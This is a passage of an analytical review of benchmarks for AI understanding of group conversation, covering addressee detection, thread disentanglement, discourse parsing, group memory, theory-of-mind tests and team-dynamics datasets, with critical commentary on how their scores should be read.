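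The labels in the table rely on hindsight. Message 3 could be a reply to either question until Priya explains herself in message 5, so a system that had to label it right away would lack evidence the annotator had.

The best published scores that Sapkota and colleagues found in May 2025 were 84.65% accuracy for addressee selection, an F1 of 70.4 for disentanglement, and an F1 of 62.77 for discourse parsing. The three systems date from 2022 and 2023, so the scores reflect older methods. Each score also depends heavily on the conversations used for testing.

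### Who is speaking

Chat logs name the author of every message, so speaker identification matters mainly for recordings. *Friends-MMC* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) is a dataset drawn from all ten seasons of *Friends*. It has more than 24,000 utterances, each with its video clip, the speaker's name, and the names and positions of the faces on screen. The speakers' names come from transcripts and subtitles. A face-recognition program named the faces in the training seasons, and people labelled those in season three, the test season. The program's names were 95% correct when checked against the human labels.

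A model receives five or eight consecutive lines of dialogue and has to say who spoke each one. It could do this from voices and lip movements alone, so one version of the test supplies a single still picture per line and no sound. On five-line scenes, random guessing scores 32%. GPT-3.5, which saw only the text, scored 37%, and GPT-4o, which also saw the pictures, scored 66%. People scored 82% on a sample of 80 scenes. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and a current one would probably get closer to the human score. With full video and sound, a program that only detects which face is talking scored 81% without using the dialogue.

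Knowing who is speaking also helps a model predict the next line. Wang and colleagues trained a small language model on the scenes and asked it to pick the real next line from ten candidates. On eight-line scenes it was right 37.0% of the time without speaker names and 49.4% with them. Consistently swapping the characters' names, so that every Ross became a Joey, barely changed accuracy (48.6%), but putting random names on the earlier lines lowered it to 43.4%. The names therefore helped mostly by showing who had said what, and hardly at all by indicating how a particular character talks.

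### Sorting interleaved threads

Conversations in support channels often get tangled because many strangers share one stream of messages. *A Large-Scale Corpus for Conversation Disentanglement* (Kummerfeld, Athreya and colleagues, 2018) contains 77,563 labelled messages from Internet Relay Chat (IRC), an old text-chat system. Of these, 2,600 come from a Linux channel that earlier researchers had used. The rest come from the support channel for the Ubuntu operating system, in samples spread between 2004 and 2018.

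Annotators linked each message to the message or messages it answered, and linked a message that opened a conversation to itself. A conversation is any set of messages connected by these links, so the annotators did not mark conversations directly. The five annotators all had a background in computer science and spent about 240 hours on the work. Several people labelled each test sample, and one of them then settled the disagreements. Kappa for the links in the test set was 0.74 before the disagreements were settled.

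By this rule, the friends' chat contains two conversations. But an annotator might reasonably decide that "So is that a yes?" also follows up Mara's own request, and add a link from message 4 to message 1, which would merge the whole chat into one conversation. Because one link can do this, the annotators agreed much less on whole conversations than on links. Their F1 for exactly matching conversations was 49.5 on the Ubuntu test set and 28.2 on the Linux channel.

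Systems have the same difficulty. Linking every message to the one before it gives an F1 of 35.0 on links and recovers no conversation exactly. The best system in the 2018 paper, which combined ten neural networks, scored 73.5 on links and 38.0 on exact conversations.

This makes the survey's 70.4 hard to interpret, since Sapkota and colleagues label it only as an F1 score. It would be lower than the 2018 result if it measured links, and far higher than the annotators' agreement with one another if it measured exact conversations, so it probably comes from a third, more lenient measure. Three other systems in their table score from 47.63 to 58.42 on the same corpus, and these scores may not share a measure either. The survey reports that a system built on discourse graphs beat GPT-4 at disentanglement, but GPT-4 dates from 2023.

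Poor disentanglement can damage the datasets that depend on it. *The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus*, a separate and much larger collection of 930,000 conversations, comes from the same channel. *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2015) describes how the corpus's makers used rules of thumb to split the group chat into two-person dialogues. When Kummerfeld and colleagues checked the results against their own labels, only 20% of the conversations were completely right or the correct beginning of a real one. The others had missing messages, messages that didn't belong, or both. A model trained on this corpus therefore learns partly from conversations that were reconstructed incorrectly.

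### Whom the speaker is addressing

The survey's 84.65% for addressee selection also comes from Ubuntu chat, where the addressee is unusually easy to find. About 48% of the messages name the person they are for. Naming the addressee helps in a crowd, and between 79 and 221 people wrote in each 500-message test sample. *Online Conversation Disentanglement with Pointer Networks* (2020) describes a typical conversation as a question from one participant, followed by answers or further questions from others, so a reply usually goes to whoever asked for help.

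Four friends at a dinner table rarely use each other's names. If Mara looks at Jonas and says "Can you ring them?", everyone present knows whom she means, but the transcript shows only "you". She could also say it to the whole table or while thinking aloud.

Recorded meetings give an idea of how common such cases are. *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (Fukuda, Kano and colleagues, 2026) uses ten sessions, with 4,051 utterances in 262 minutes, from AMI, a corpus of mostly staged four-person meetings. Only 30.7% of the utterances were addressed to one particular person, while 47.6% were addressed to the group and 21.7% to nobody. The last two shares depend partly on the team's conversion rules, which count an utterance with several labels as addressed to the group and one with no label as addressed to nobody. A test that only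 accepts one name as an answer would have no right answer for 69% of these utterances, and a program that always answered "group" would be right nearly half the time.

AMI's addressee labels are also less certain than a single score suggests. Trained annotators who could consult the entire meeting still agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.45 to 0.56. Fukuda and colleagues then had people and models judge each utterance without seeing what came later, as a participant would have to. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received sound and video, did better than models that read only the transcript, but people did better still. The human judges were not native English speakers, so the gap would probably be larger for native speakers. However, they judged only 347 utterances from two meetings, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is a 2025 model.

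However, the text-only models beat the people at predicting who would speak next, a task that other researchers have set for student teams. The people's F1 was about 60. The earlier conversation helped the models most, and they apparently got little from the raw sound and pictures.

Other tests suggest that the Ubuntu score doesn't carry over. Fukuda and colleagues cite a benchmark of three-person conversations on which a language model scored close to chance, even with an accurate transcript. *Know Your Role, Take Your Turn* (2026) reviews research from 2023 to 2025 and reports that language models are more brittle at recognising addressees than at choosing replies, especially when nobody states the addressee. *On the Structure of Address in Multi-Party Dialogue* (2026) proposes replacing discrete addressee labels with continuous levels. That would suit Mara's request, which could be addressed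 mainly to Jonas while leaving the others free to answer.

### What each utterance does

The ICSI recordings of 75 natural meetings have dialogue-act labels. The only score on these meetings in Sapkota and colleagues' tables is an F1 of 29.11. The same system scored 50.3 on a set of clips from MELD and IEMOCAP. The two sets have different lists of acts, so the comparison is rough, but it is consistent with ordinary meetings being harder than scripted or acted scenes.

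A dialogue act can depend on the activity as well as the words. STAC, a corpus of chats between people playing the board game Settlers of Catan online, uses only five acts: offer, counter-offer, acceptance, refusal and other. In *Discourse Structure and Dialogue Acts in Multiparty Dialogue*, Asher, Hunter and colleagues label "Anybody have any sheep?" as an offer, because a player who asks for sheep is proposing a trade. Annotators also recorded the addressee (here, everyone) and what the player wanted to give and receive, leaving blank anything the message didn't specify.

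The game log contains information that the players hide from one another. In one exchange, a player asks whether anyone has ore, and another answers "nope sorry" while holding two. The correct label for the reply is refusal, and a system could assign it without noticing that the reply is false.

### What each utterance responds to

STAC was also, as far as its makers knew, the first corpus with full discourse structures for group dialogue. The published version has 1,081 dialogues, divided into 10,678 short units, usually clauses. These are joined by 10,513 links of 16 types, including explanation, contrast and correction. Four annotators without expertise in linguistics trained on 22 negotiations, and experts then revised their work over at least five rounds. Where two people annotated the same dialogue, their agreement (kappa) was 0.72 on which units to link and 0.58 on the type of link.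 Release notes from IRIT, a French research institute, give the current total as 45 games with three or more players.

Group talk needs a more flexible structure than the trees used in many theories of written text. In one STAC game, a player offers a sheep for wheat, three others turn him down, and he replies "kk" (okay) to all three at once. His reply has three parents, so the links form a diamond. Some messages respond to events instead of other messages. "Fast mover!" makes sense only because another player has just built a settlement. For this reason, *Llamipa* (2024) describes two versions of the corpus, one with the chat alone and one that adds the game's events. An assistant in Mara's chat would have a similar problem if Jonas wrote "Finally!" as Tom walked through the door.

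A discourse parser can get a link right but mislabel the relation, so researchers report one F1 score for links alone and another that requires both to be correct. The survey's 62.77 on STAC must be the second kind, because the survey lists 55.7 for an older system that scored 73.2 on links alone. Llamipa, a language model fine-tuned for the task, scored 60.7.

*DraDDP* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,374 annotated subtitle lines from the first season of *Friends*, in 495 segments with sound and video. Annotator agreement (kappa) was 0.91 for links and 0.60 for relation types. Fine-tuned open models with seven or eight billion parameters scored up to 85.0 on links, and up to 55.1 when the relation type also had to be correct.

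About 82% of the links in DraDDP go to the immediately preceding line, so a program that always chose that line would score roughly 82. The same strategy scores only 58.4 on STAC. The sitcom characters in DraDDP mostly answer whoever has just spoken, while the players bargaining by chat in STAC often respond to something further back. A link score of 85 on DraDDP is only about three points better than always choosing the preceding line, and a lower score on STAC could reflect more understanding.

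More speakers made it harder for a model using text and sound to find what a line responds to. It scored 84.9 on DraDDP's links and 92.4 on those in MODDP, a Chinese corpus of two-person television dialogue. When it also had to name the relation correctly, its scores were nearly the same, at 55.1 and 54.9. Adding sound to the text raised this stricter score on DraDDP by 1.5 points, or around 15 of the 965 test lines, which could be chance.

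*Molweni* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2020), the largest group corpus with discourse links, contains 10,000 short dialogues from Ubuntu chat, with 88,303 utterances in total. Ten hired computer science students annotated them. Kappa was 0.91 for the links, but this overstates how far the students agreed independently, because the source data already had reply links between different speakers and the students accepted most of them. For links and relation types together, kappa was 0.56, close to STAC's.

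### Questions about the conversation

Question answering tests several of these abilities together. Molweni's annotators also wrote 30,066 questions about the dialogues. Most have an answer that appears word for word in the text, but 4,287 can't be answered from the dialogue, so a system has to recognise when the answer is missing.

Two volunteers who had not worked on the annotation scored an F1 of 80.2 on the test questions, a measure of word overlap with the expected answers. The best model in the 2020 paper, a version of Google's BERT, scored 67.7. On SQuAD 2.0, a similar test with ordinary written passages, the model scored 89.1 and people 89.4. Both scored lower on the chats, but the model's score dropped about twice as far. BERT is now very old, and a current model would probably do much better.

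One of BERT's mistakes is typical of group conversation. When asked who had requested an address, it named the wrong participant, and Li and colleagues point out that his name was the closest one to the word "address". BERT had treated the chat as continuous text, in which a nearby name is a reasonable guess. Molweni seldom tests this weakness directly, because only 4.7% of its questions begin with "who". Another 71.7% begin with "what", and a model can answer many of those without knowing who was speaking. With the same mix, a dataset about the friends' chat would have far more questions about what time the table was free than about who had agreed to ring.

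### Two-person data in group benchmarks

Sapkota and colleagues list some two-party datasets as multi-party, including DailyDialog and, by Liu and colleagues' classification, MODDP. Liu and colleagues' own DraDDP is mixed, since 38% of its segments have only one or two speakers. Molweni is mixed too, with two speakers in 2,117 of its 10,000 dialogues. As with MELD, the average over such a mixture can hide poor results on the group items, because finding the addressee, or the message that a reply responds to, is much easier when only two people are talking.

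The mixture also affects the survey's conclusion that systems often exceed 80% on tasks such as turn detection and choosing an addressee. Two of its three turn-detection scores come from two-person conversations, 90.3 on DailyDialog and 83.13 on CCPE, where one person asks another about films. The third comes from a custom dataset. With only two speakers, a system has to detect when one has finished but not work out who goes next. The survey's best dialogue-act score, 79.66, also comes from DailyDialog, while the score on ICSI's real meetings is 29.11. Researchers could avoid the confusion by reporting results separately by number of speakers, which requires no new annotation.

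### When the answer depends on who asks

The questions so far have the same answer no matter who asks. But if the friends' chat had an assistant, Jonas and Priya could both ask it "What did I agree to do?" Jonas agreed to ring the restaurant, and Priya didn't agree to do anything. *GroupMemBench*, the May 2026 test of memory over synthetic group chats, is built around such cases and gives the asker's identity with every question.

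The chats imitate workplace channels in technology, healthcare, manufacturing and finance, with 30,000 messages and 6 to 18 participants in each. A program chose the project, the author and the message to reply to, and GPT-5 then wrote the text in the author's assigned style. About a quarter of the replies disagree with an earlier point, roughly 5% of messages contain a deliberate mistake, and some decisions change later.

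The questions are of six types, three of which depend on individual speakers. Knowledge-update questions ask about a decision that people have since changed. Term-ambiguity questions use a word that means different things to different colleagues, such as "token", which is a piece of text to a language-model engineer and a login credential to a security-system designer. User-implicit questions refer to the asker only as "I". The other three types require combining several messages (multi-hop), working out dates (temporal), or recognising that the chat contains no answer (abstention).

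The researchers tested eight ways of storing and searching the messages. For all eight, GPT-5 both wrote and graded the final answers. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The numbers of questions are calculated from the published percentages.

| Question type | Questions | BM25 (keyword search) | Hindsight (memory system) | Best of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 182 | 40.1 | 42.3 | 42.3 |
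| Knowledge update | 107 | 25.2 | 17.8 | 27.1 |
| Term ambiguity | 106 | 14.2 | 37.7 | 37.7 |
| User-implicit | 49 | 40.8 | 40.8 | 46.9 |
| Temporal | 162 | 54.9 | 54.9 | 54.9 |
| Abstention | 109 | 78.0 | 77.1 | 82.6 |
| All | 715 | 43.2 | 46.0 | 46.0 |

Hindsight, the best system overall, beat keyword search by only 20 questions out of 715, which could be chance. Its one clear advantage was on term ambiguity, where keyword search fails because the asker and the relevant message use different words. Mem0, another memory system, answered only 5 of the 107 knowledge-update questions correctly. The paper attributes this to Mem0 storing new statements alongside outdated ones.

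Most errors occurred because the system never found the relevant message. This happened on 41% to 79% of questions, depending on the system, while 7% to 24% failed even though the system had found the message. Term ambiguity was the exception, with accuracy below 40% in almost every case even when the right message was available, so better search alone wouldn't solve it.

The low totals don't mean that an assistant would fail more than half of a team's ordinary questions, because the test was built to be difficult. During construction, a simpler agent tried to answer each question from messages it had retrieved, and the program made the question harder until the agent failed. This filter may also have biased the comparison between systems. If the agent searched by meaning instead of by keywords, the filter would have removed many questions that suit systems that search the same way and kept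 ones that suit BM25. The paper's conclusion that the memory systems on average add little to raw text would then be too strong.

The test also has the fewest questions of the type that only a group assistant has to handle. It has 49 user-implicit questions, such as "What did I agree to do?", of which 28 are about the technology chats and only two are about healthcare. One more correct answer raises the score on this type by two points, so the benchmark can't yet rank systems by how well they remember who is asking.

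## Beliefs, roles and relationships within the group

A system can follow every thread of a conversation without noticing that one participant has missed something. Suppose the four friends are sitting together when Tom steps outside to take a call. While he is gone, Mara tells the others that the Lebanese place has lost their booking, and they switch to an Italian one round the corner. Tom comes back and nobody mentions the change. Jonas tells a story about his landlord, and all four laugh. Annotators would label these lines as joy and rate everyone as engaged, and a discourse parser would link each reply to the right line, but none of this would show that Tom still expects to eat at the Lebanese place.

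To catch this, a system has to work out what each participant knows or believes. This ability to infer what others know, believe, want or feel is called theory of mind. Tom's belief that they are eating Lebanese food is first-order, because it is about the world. Mara's belief that Tom has heard about the change is second-order, because it is about somebody else's belief. Mara's mistake matters as much as Tom's, since she would tell him about the change if she realised he had missed it.

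A system may also need to know how the participants relate to one another, including who leads, who gets on badly with whom, and whether the group is cohesive. A colleague who attended the same meetings would usually know this, but transcripts rarely include it.

### Who was in the room

Psychologists have long tested children's understanding of false beliefs with the story of Sally and Anne. Sally puts an object somewhere and leaves, Anne moves it, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) moves this test into group conversation. It contains 256 conversations written by a language model, in which strangers make small talk about a topic such as pets. Two or three characters begin, and others join or leave as the subject changes. In one, Linda tells David and Sally about her new golden retriever while Kailey is away getting a coffee.

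Their pipeline then produced a factual question about the missed information, with one answer based on the whole conversation and another based only on the parts Kailey heard. It used these to build six types of question, all of which depend on who knows the dog's breed.

| Question | Form of the answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | free text | she doesn't know |
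| The same question | choice of two | she doesn't know |
| Who could say what breed the dog is? | list | Linda, David, Sally |
| Could David say? (repeated for each person) | yes or no | yes |
| Linda has a golden retriever. Who knows this? | list | Linda, David, Sally |
| Does Sally know this? (repeated for each person) | yes or no | yes |

The model receives the whole conversation, including what Kailey missed, so it has to separate what she knows from the rest. The wrong answers to the belief questions were written to share more words with the conversation than the right ones, which penalises a model that merely matches words. Crowd workers checked the conversations and the belief answers, and the team removed the 8.6% of question sets that the workers marked as wrong.

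Under the main score, All, a model gets credit for a piece of information only if it correctly answers every question about that information except the free-text one. A stricter score, All*, includes the free-text question. Computer science students scored 87.5% on All. GPT-4, prompted to think step by step, scored 26.6% in June 2023 and 14.8% in October, although the model version was nominally the same.

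The human score is rough, because the students solved only 32 sets and got 28 right. They also answered just three of the six question types, since the yes-or-no questions would have repeated the lists. Models had to answer all six types, so they had more chances to make a mistake. Judging by the size of the dataset, All* requires about fourteen correct answers per piece of information. A model that got 95% of its answers right, with errors spread at random, would score only about 50%.

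Still, an all-or-nothing score can reveal a weakness that an average hides. In 2023 the models did better on the two-option belief question than on listing who knew the fact, even though working out what Kailey believes requires first working out what she heard. Kim and colleagues call this success "illusory" theory of mind. A smaller model they fine-tuned on conversations about other topics matched people on the individual question types but scored only 53.7% on All.

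The two-option question has another weakness. It always concerns the person who missed something, so the correct option is always the one based on less information. A program that always picked that option would get a perfect score without reading the conversation, which makes high scores on such questions hard to interpret. *XToM* (2025) adapted FANToM's belief questions for several languages. On the English ones, GPT-4o was right 94.2% of the time, and DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason before answering, was right 98.3% of the time. GPT-3.5 had scored 44.1%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

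Open models that answer without extended reasoning still score low on All*, according to results that Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) published in *CogRSI* in November.

| Model | Single answer | Vote among nine answers | CogRSI method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 8.0 | 18.0 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 3.0 | 16.9 | 25.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0 | 4.3 | 12.8 |

Their method first has the model mark who witnessed each utterance. The model then answers six times, four from the point of view of the character the question is about and two from the plain conversation. If the answers conflict, one more call chooses between the top two, using a short rule about how people come to know things. Voting alone more than doubled the smaller Qwen model's score, so that model must have made many of its errors only some of the time.

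The experiments had the models' reasoning mode switched off, so the strongest systems of late 2026 would probably do much better than the table shows. In the published results compared in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026), reasoning models had a larger lead over other models on FANToM than on any other benchmark. De Haan and colleagues suggest that FANToM's all-or-nothing scoring rewards consistency, which reasoning improves.

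An assistant could score perfectly on FANToM and still miss much of what it needs to know about Tom. Everyone present in FANToM's conversations hears and remembers everything, so a list of who joined and left is enough to work out who knows what. In a real meeting, Tom could be in his chair reading messages while Mara announces the change, or he could be outside and learn about it from the restaurant's website. FANToM's characters are also strangers, so they lack most of what friends know about one another before they start talking.

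### Helping, misleading and hiding

People can also hold different beliefs because somebody misled them. *MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024) tests this with simulated household scenes, shown partly in video and partly in text, in which one character helps or hinders another or acts independently. It is one of the few tests with questions about intentions towards another person, though its scenes have only two people and so are not group conversation.

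The same behaviour often fits several explanations. If Jessica sends Kevin to a cabinet and the magazine he wants isn't there, she may have lied or made a mistake. Each question therefore includes part of the explanation. For example, a question may state that Jessica knew what was in the cabinet, then ask whether she was helping, hindering or indifferent. The 900 questions are divided equally among beliefs about the physical world, social goals, and beliefs about the other person's goal.

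Eighteen people answered a sample of 90 questions and averaged 93.5%. The best general-purpose model in 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 56.4%, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three options. One open model, Llava 1.6 34B, scored 93.6% on beliefs about the world but 37.2% on social goals. Most models could work out what Mary believed when the question assumed she was trying to help, but failed when it assumed she was trying to hinder. GPT-4o scored only 53.2% even when the researchers gave it a correct list of the characters' actions, so visual errors were not its main problem.

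Shi and colleagues' own method, LIMP, reached 76.6% by working backwards. For each possible explanation H, it asks a language model how likely each action and remark would be if H were true, given what had happened before, and multiplies the answers:

P(H | what happened) ∝ P(H) × ∏ P(action | H, history) × ∏ P(remark | H, history)

Suppose Jessica knows that the cabinet is empty and sends Kevin there. If she is equally likely beforehand to be helping him, hindering him or indifferent, and would send him there with probability 0.02, 0.60 and 0.18 respectively, then the probability that she is hindering him is 0.60 / 0.80, or 75%. The method works because language models are better at producing a plausible lie than at spotting one. *Who Knows What* (2026) tests a newer method on the same benchmark.

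Social-deduction games combine deception with real group conversation. In Werewolf, a few players secretly play the wolves, and the rest try to identify them through discussion. The Idiap Wolf corpus contains recordings of groups playing this game. The survey *Towards Social AI* (Lee et al.) uses such games to explain why social understanding is hard. A player may need several rounds of discussion to decide that two others are allies because they trust each other readily, and that a third, who is evasive, is probably an enemy.

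Such games are useful for benchmarks because the hidden roles are recorded, so annotators don't have to vote on the correct answer as they do for emotion. But the record shows only who the wolf is, and a theory-of-mind test would also need to know whom each player suspected at a given moment. The players' votes reveal some of these suspicions, though a wolf will vote to mislead. Unlike FANToM, these games can also test beliefs that differ even though all the players heard the same discussion.

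### Reasoning about minds or recognising the puzzle

Researchers disagree about what a high score on any of these tests shows. The model may work out what each person could have seen and heard, or it may recognise a kind of puzzle common in its training text. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman found that GPT-3 failed false-belief stories after changes that look trivial to people. De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories on the same principles, so that newer models could not have memorised them. Anthropic's Claude scored 10 out of 14 with reasoning switched on and 7 with it off.

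With reasoning on, Claude lost points only on two types of story, which nearly every model failed. In one story, Adu lays a flower on a chest and leaves for school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Asked where Adu will look when he returns, Claude called the story a classic false-belief task and answered that he will look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues count this as wrong, presumably because Adu would see as he walked in that the flower was gone. They argue that the model's errors come from failing to picture the scene, not from pattern matching. But a model that had memorized the standard puzzle would make the same mistake, so the example fits both explanations.

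Models fail some theory-of-mind questions for reasons that have little to do with reasoning about beliefs. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) attributes many failures on altered stories to a weak grasp of the physical world, such as not realising that people can see what is inside a transparent bag. *Mind the Perspective* (2026) describes a FANToM question in which Victor leaves a conversation and comes back, and the model is asked who Victor believes joined later. The answer is Victor himself, but the model failed to connect "joined the conversation later" with his return. Such a misreading lowers the score without showing whether the model can track beliefs, although an assistant that made the same error would still be wrong about what Victor believes.

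The sceptics' best evidence is that GPT-4o's answers are inconsistent. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) defines theory of mind as a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. Anyone with such a model should be able to predict actions from beliefs and infer beliefs from actions. GPT-4o came close to human judgments on a simple task but failed a logically equivalent one, and its predictions of what people would do often didn't fit its own inferences about what they thought. Because GPT-4o is a 2024 model, the paper's method is now more useful than its findings.

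The CogRSI experiments show that high accuracy is weak evidence of sound reasoning. Zheng and colleagues had a language model write rules for working out who knows what, keeping those that raised its score. They then had two other models translate each proposed rule into code, and ran the code on thousands of small stories with known answers. Of the 330 rules that could be judged, 286 (86.7%) gave a wrong answer in at least one situation within their stated scope. Under one rule, for example, a character who was present when something happened knows about it, which is false if she was asleep. Yet the system got 96.6% of 800 new pairs of stories right with one set of these learned rules, compared with 94.5% with a correct rule written by experts.

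The model didn't simply obey its rules, so this isn't proof that a model can pass with the wrong theory. When a story contradicted a rule, following the rule spoiled a correct answer only 8.6% of the time. Some other ability, which the experiment doesn't identify, must have produced the right answers in the remaining cases.

Paired stories are a better test than single questions. The two versions differ in one detail, such as whether Tom was in the room when Mara spoke, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. A model that always says "he doesn't know" would score zero on such pairs. FANToM's lists offer similar protection because some of the characters do know. Current reasoning models are clearly better than the models of 2023 at tracking who knows what, and an assistant needs this ability to notice that Tom was absent. Having it doesn't guarantee that the assistant would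 tell Tom what he missed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports the criticism that most benchmarks measure only "literal" theory of mind, the ability to state what others think, and never check whether a model acts on it.

### Twelve student teams over a semester

Roles and relationships take longer to form than beliefs, so a few minutes of conversation reveal little about them. Most group corpora contain single meetings, often between strangers. *Langitudinal Bilingual Dataset for Modeling Multi-Party Social Dynamics* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes TIDES, a dataset that follows 12 student teams at Korean universities through a semester. It covers 88 meetings, about 110 hours and 75,971 utterances. The teams had three to five members each (50 people in all) and worked together for 6 to 12 weeks on projects that counted towards their grades. Seven teams spoke mainly Korean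 and five mainly English.

Software transcribed the recordings, assigned the speakers, replaced the names and translated the Korean into English. At least one member of each team then corrected the transcripts against the audio. The public release contains only the transcripts, so nobody can use it to study tone of voice or gaze.

TIDES has three sets of labels, which come from different people.

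| Label | Who supplied it | What it describes | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction type | outside annotators, then a model | one utterance | 15 types, such as giving information |
| Emergent role | teammates, after each meeting | one person in one meeting | 13 roles, such as coordinator or critic |
| Team stage | the whole team, at the end of the semester | one meeting | 5 stages |

Three crowd workers labelled the interaction type of each utterance in a sample, reading the ten utterances before it and the ten after. They agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.40, about the same as the students who labelled MELD. Lee and colleagues kept the 5,705 utterances on which at least two workers chose the same label. If all 260 workers labelled the hundred utterances they were assigned, the sample had nearly 8,700, so about a third were discarded, probably including the hardest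 to label. A fine-tuned model then labelled the other 70,266 utterances in the dataset. It had matched the human labels 69% of the time, but it was tested only on utterances where at least two workers had agreed.

The rare types are affected most, and they are often the interesting ones. Crowd workers supplied only 66 examples of "social negative" behaviour, such as hostile remarks, while the full dataset has 465, so most of them came from a model. The human labels, which the dataset marks separately, are the better starting point for studying conflict in these teams.

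Roles in TIDES are emergent, meaning that nobody assigned them to the members. After each meeting, the members answered nine questions about each teammate, such as whether that person had actively led the discussion. The answers give each person scores for dominance, sociability and task orientation. Lee and colleagues compared each score with all the ratings the team had given so far, then labelled the person with whichever of 13 roles had the closest profile.

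Roles are relative to the team, which gives odd results when everyone is polite. At one team's first meeting, a member averaged more than 4 out of 5 on all three scales and received the role "power seeker". Teammates know far more about one another than outside annotators do, but they have to keep working together, which probably raises their ratings. The dataset includes the raw scores, which are safer to use than the role names.

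The stages come from the psychologist Bruce Tuckman's theory that teams pass through forming, storming (open conflict), norming (settling on rules), performing and adjourning. At the end of the semester, each team looked back over its meetings and agreed on a stage for each one. A team given five stages in order will tend to label its meetings in that order. The one team whose full record appears in the paper did this, moving through all five stages without returning to an earlier one. Its labels may therefore reflect when the meetings took place, or the theory, as much as how the team was getting on at the time.

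### Predicting the next speaker and writing the next line

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B, an open language model, to predict who would speak next from the last five turns. They trained it on nine of these teams and tested it on two others, with 5,094 test cases.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 30.2 |
| Gemma without fine-tuning | 43.6 |
| Whoever most often follows the current speaker | 50.8 |
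| GPT-5.4 without fine-tuning | 62.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 without fine-tuning | 63.3 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma, speakers and words | 64.5 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma, speakers, words, roles and stages | 64.8 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma, speakers, roles and stages, no words | 65.7 |

The fine-tuned model beat the simple rule based on who usually follows whom by 13.8 points. Its lead over Opus 4.6 is doubtful, because 154 of the requests to Opus failed and counted as errors, and Opus reached 65.0% when Lee and colleagues resent them. The last row shows that the fine-tuned model did slightly better when it couldn't see what was said in the meeting, so it must rely largely on the pattern of turns. For example, if two people have just been alternating, one of them will probably speak next.

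Adding role and stage labels to the words and speakers raised accuracy by only 0.3 points, or about 15 test cases. This is weak evidence that knowing who is the critic or the coordinator helps to predict a conversation, at least over five turns. Accuracy was higher in "performing" meetings (70.3%) than in "forming" ones (57.8%), which fits the theory that established teams become more predictable. But the test set had only two teams, so one unusually regular team could produce the same gap.

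Predicting the type of the next utterance was much harder. The fine-tuned model was right 33.0% of the time, compared with 30.1% for always answering "giving information". Little of this ability transferred to other groups. On AMI's mostly staged meetings, a model trained only on TIDES scored 35.3% or 40.0%, depending on how the researchers divided the training data into utterances. A similar model with no training on meetings scored 34.9%.

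Lee and colleagues then tested whether a model that had learned a team's patterns would also write better contributions. They had Gemma continue real meetings for one, three or five turns, with and without fine-tuning. Sixty-six people from outside the teams compared pairs of continuations. They preferred the untuned model 21.1% of the time and the fine-tuned one 9.3%, and called 69.5% of the pairs ties. On a five-point scale, they rated the untuned model's lines 3.99 for naturalness and 4.10 for coherence, and the fine-tuned model's 3.07 and 2.78.

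The fine-tuned model did better on the automatic measures. It chose the right person for the next turn 49% of the time, compared with 14% for the untuned model, and was far less likely to invent speakers who weren't in the meeting. The untuned model's continuations were polished but often off topic, and the evaluators still liked them.

The evaluators' preference persisted after the researchers corrected the missing punctuation and cut-off sentences in the fine-tuned model's output, so those errors explain little of it. A more plausible reason is that the evaluators didn't know the teams. Real project talk is full of fragments and references that only the team understands, so a model that imitates it well will sound incoherent to a stranger. Members of the two test teams could have judged whether a line sounded like their own meetings, but they weren't the evaluators. The experiment is good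 evidence that predicting turns and writing lines that outsiders like are separate skills, but it provides little evidence about which model a team would prefer in its meetings.

### Rapport, leadership and cohesion

A role belongs to one person. An emergent leader, for example, is someone the others follow although nobody put that person in charge. Rapport is how well two people get on. Four friends make six pairs, or twelve relationships if each side gives its own rating, since the two ratings can differ: Priya may like Jonas less than he likes her. Cohesion is how strongly the whole group holds together and how much its members want to go on working together.

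Researchers have used MPIIGroupInteraction to detect low rapport and emergent leaders. Müller and colleagues' agreement ratings for listeners' responses in those German discussions could also show who tends to side with whom. The annotators were fairly consistent, with a correlation of 0.62 between one annotator and the average of the other two. The best baseline predicted the ratings only slightly better than always guessing the average, with a mean squared error of 0.061 against 0.066. Listeners rarely signal disagreement with a nod or a murmur, so models have few training examples of the responses that would reveal a strained relationship.

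Outsiders can judge a group's mood from a clip, as three experts did when they labelled harmony in Nguyen and Chew's recordings. Trust is harder to see from outside, and group members are better placed to report it, as they did in GroupAffect-4. TIDES comes closer to measuring cohesion, because after every meeting the members rated eleven statements about working together, including "I trust each team member can complete his/her work on time". Lee and colleagues have not yet tried to predict these ratings from the transcripts.

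An average can hide differences between members here, as it can for engagement. After one team's first meeting, four of the five members gave 5 out of 5 to the statement that everyone clearly knew their roles. The fifth gave it 3, but the average was still 4.6.

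## Timing: when an agent should speak and when it should stay silent

An assistant that realizes Tom missed the change of restaurant still has to decide whether and when to tell him. It could interrupt Jonas's story about his landlord, wait until it ends, or say nothing in case Mara remembers to tell him. Research on timing studies whether a particular participant should speak or stay silent at a given point in a conversation. Silence is the right answer most of the time, so a test has to give credit for staying quiet as well as for speaking up.

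### Pauses and reasons to speak

Voice assistants already make a simpler decision, whether the user has finished talking, usually by waiting for a silence. This is unreliable even with one user because, as *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025) notes, pauses within a turn are typically longer than the gaps between turns. Groups are harder still because any of several people could speak next. In ten of AMI's mostly staged meetings, Fukuda and colleagues found that the same person carried on after 36.3% of utterances, and after the rest any of the three others could have taken over.

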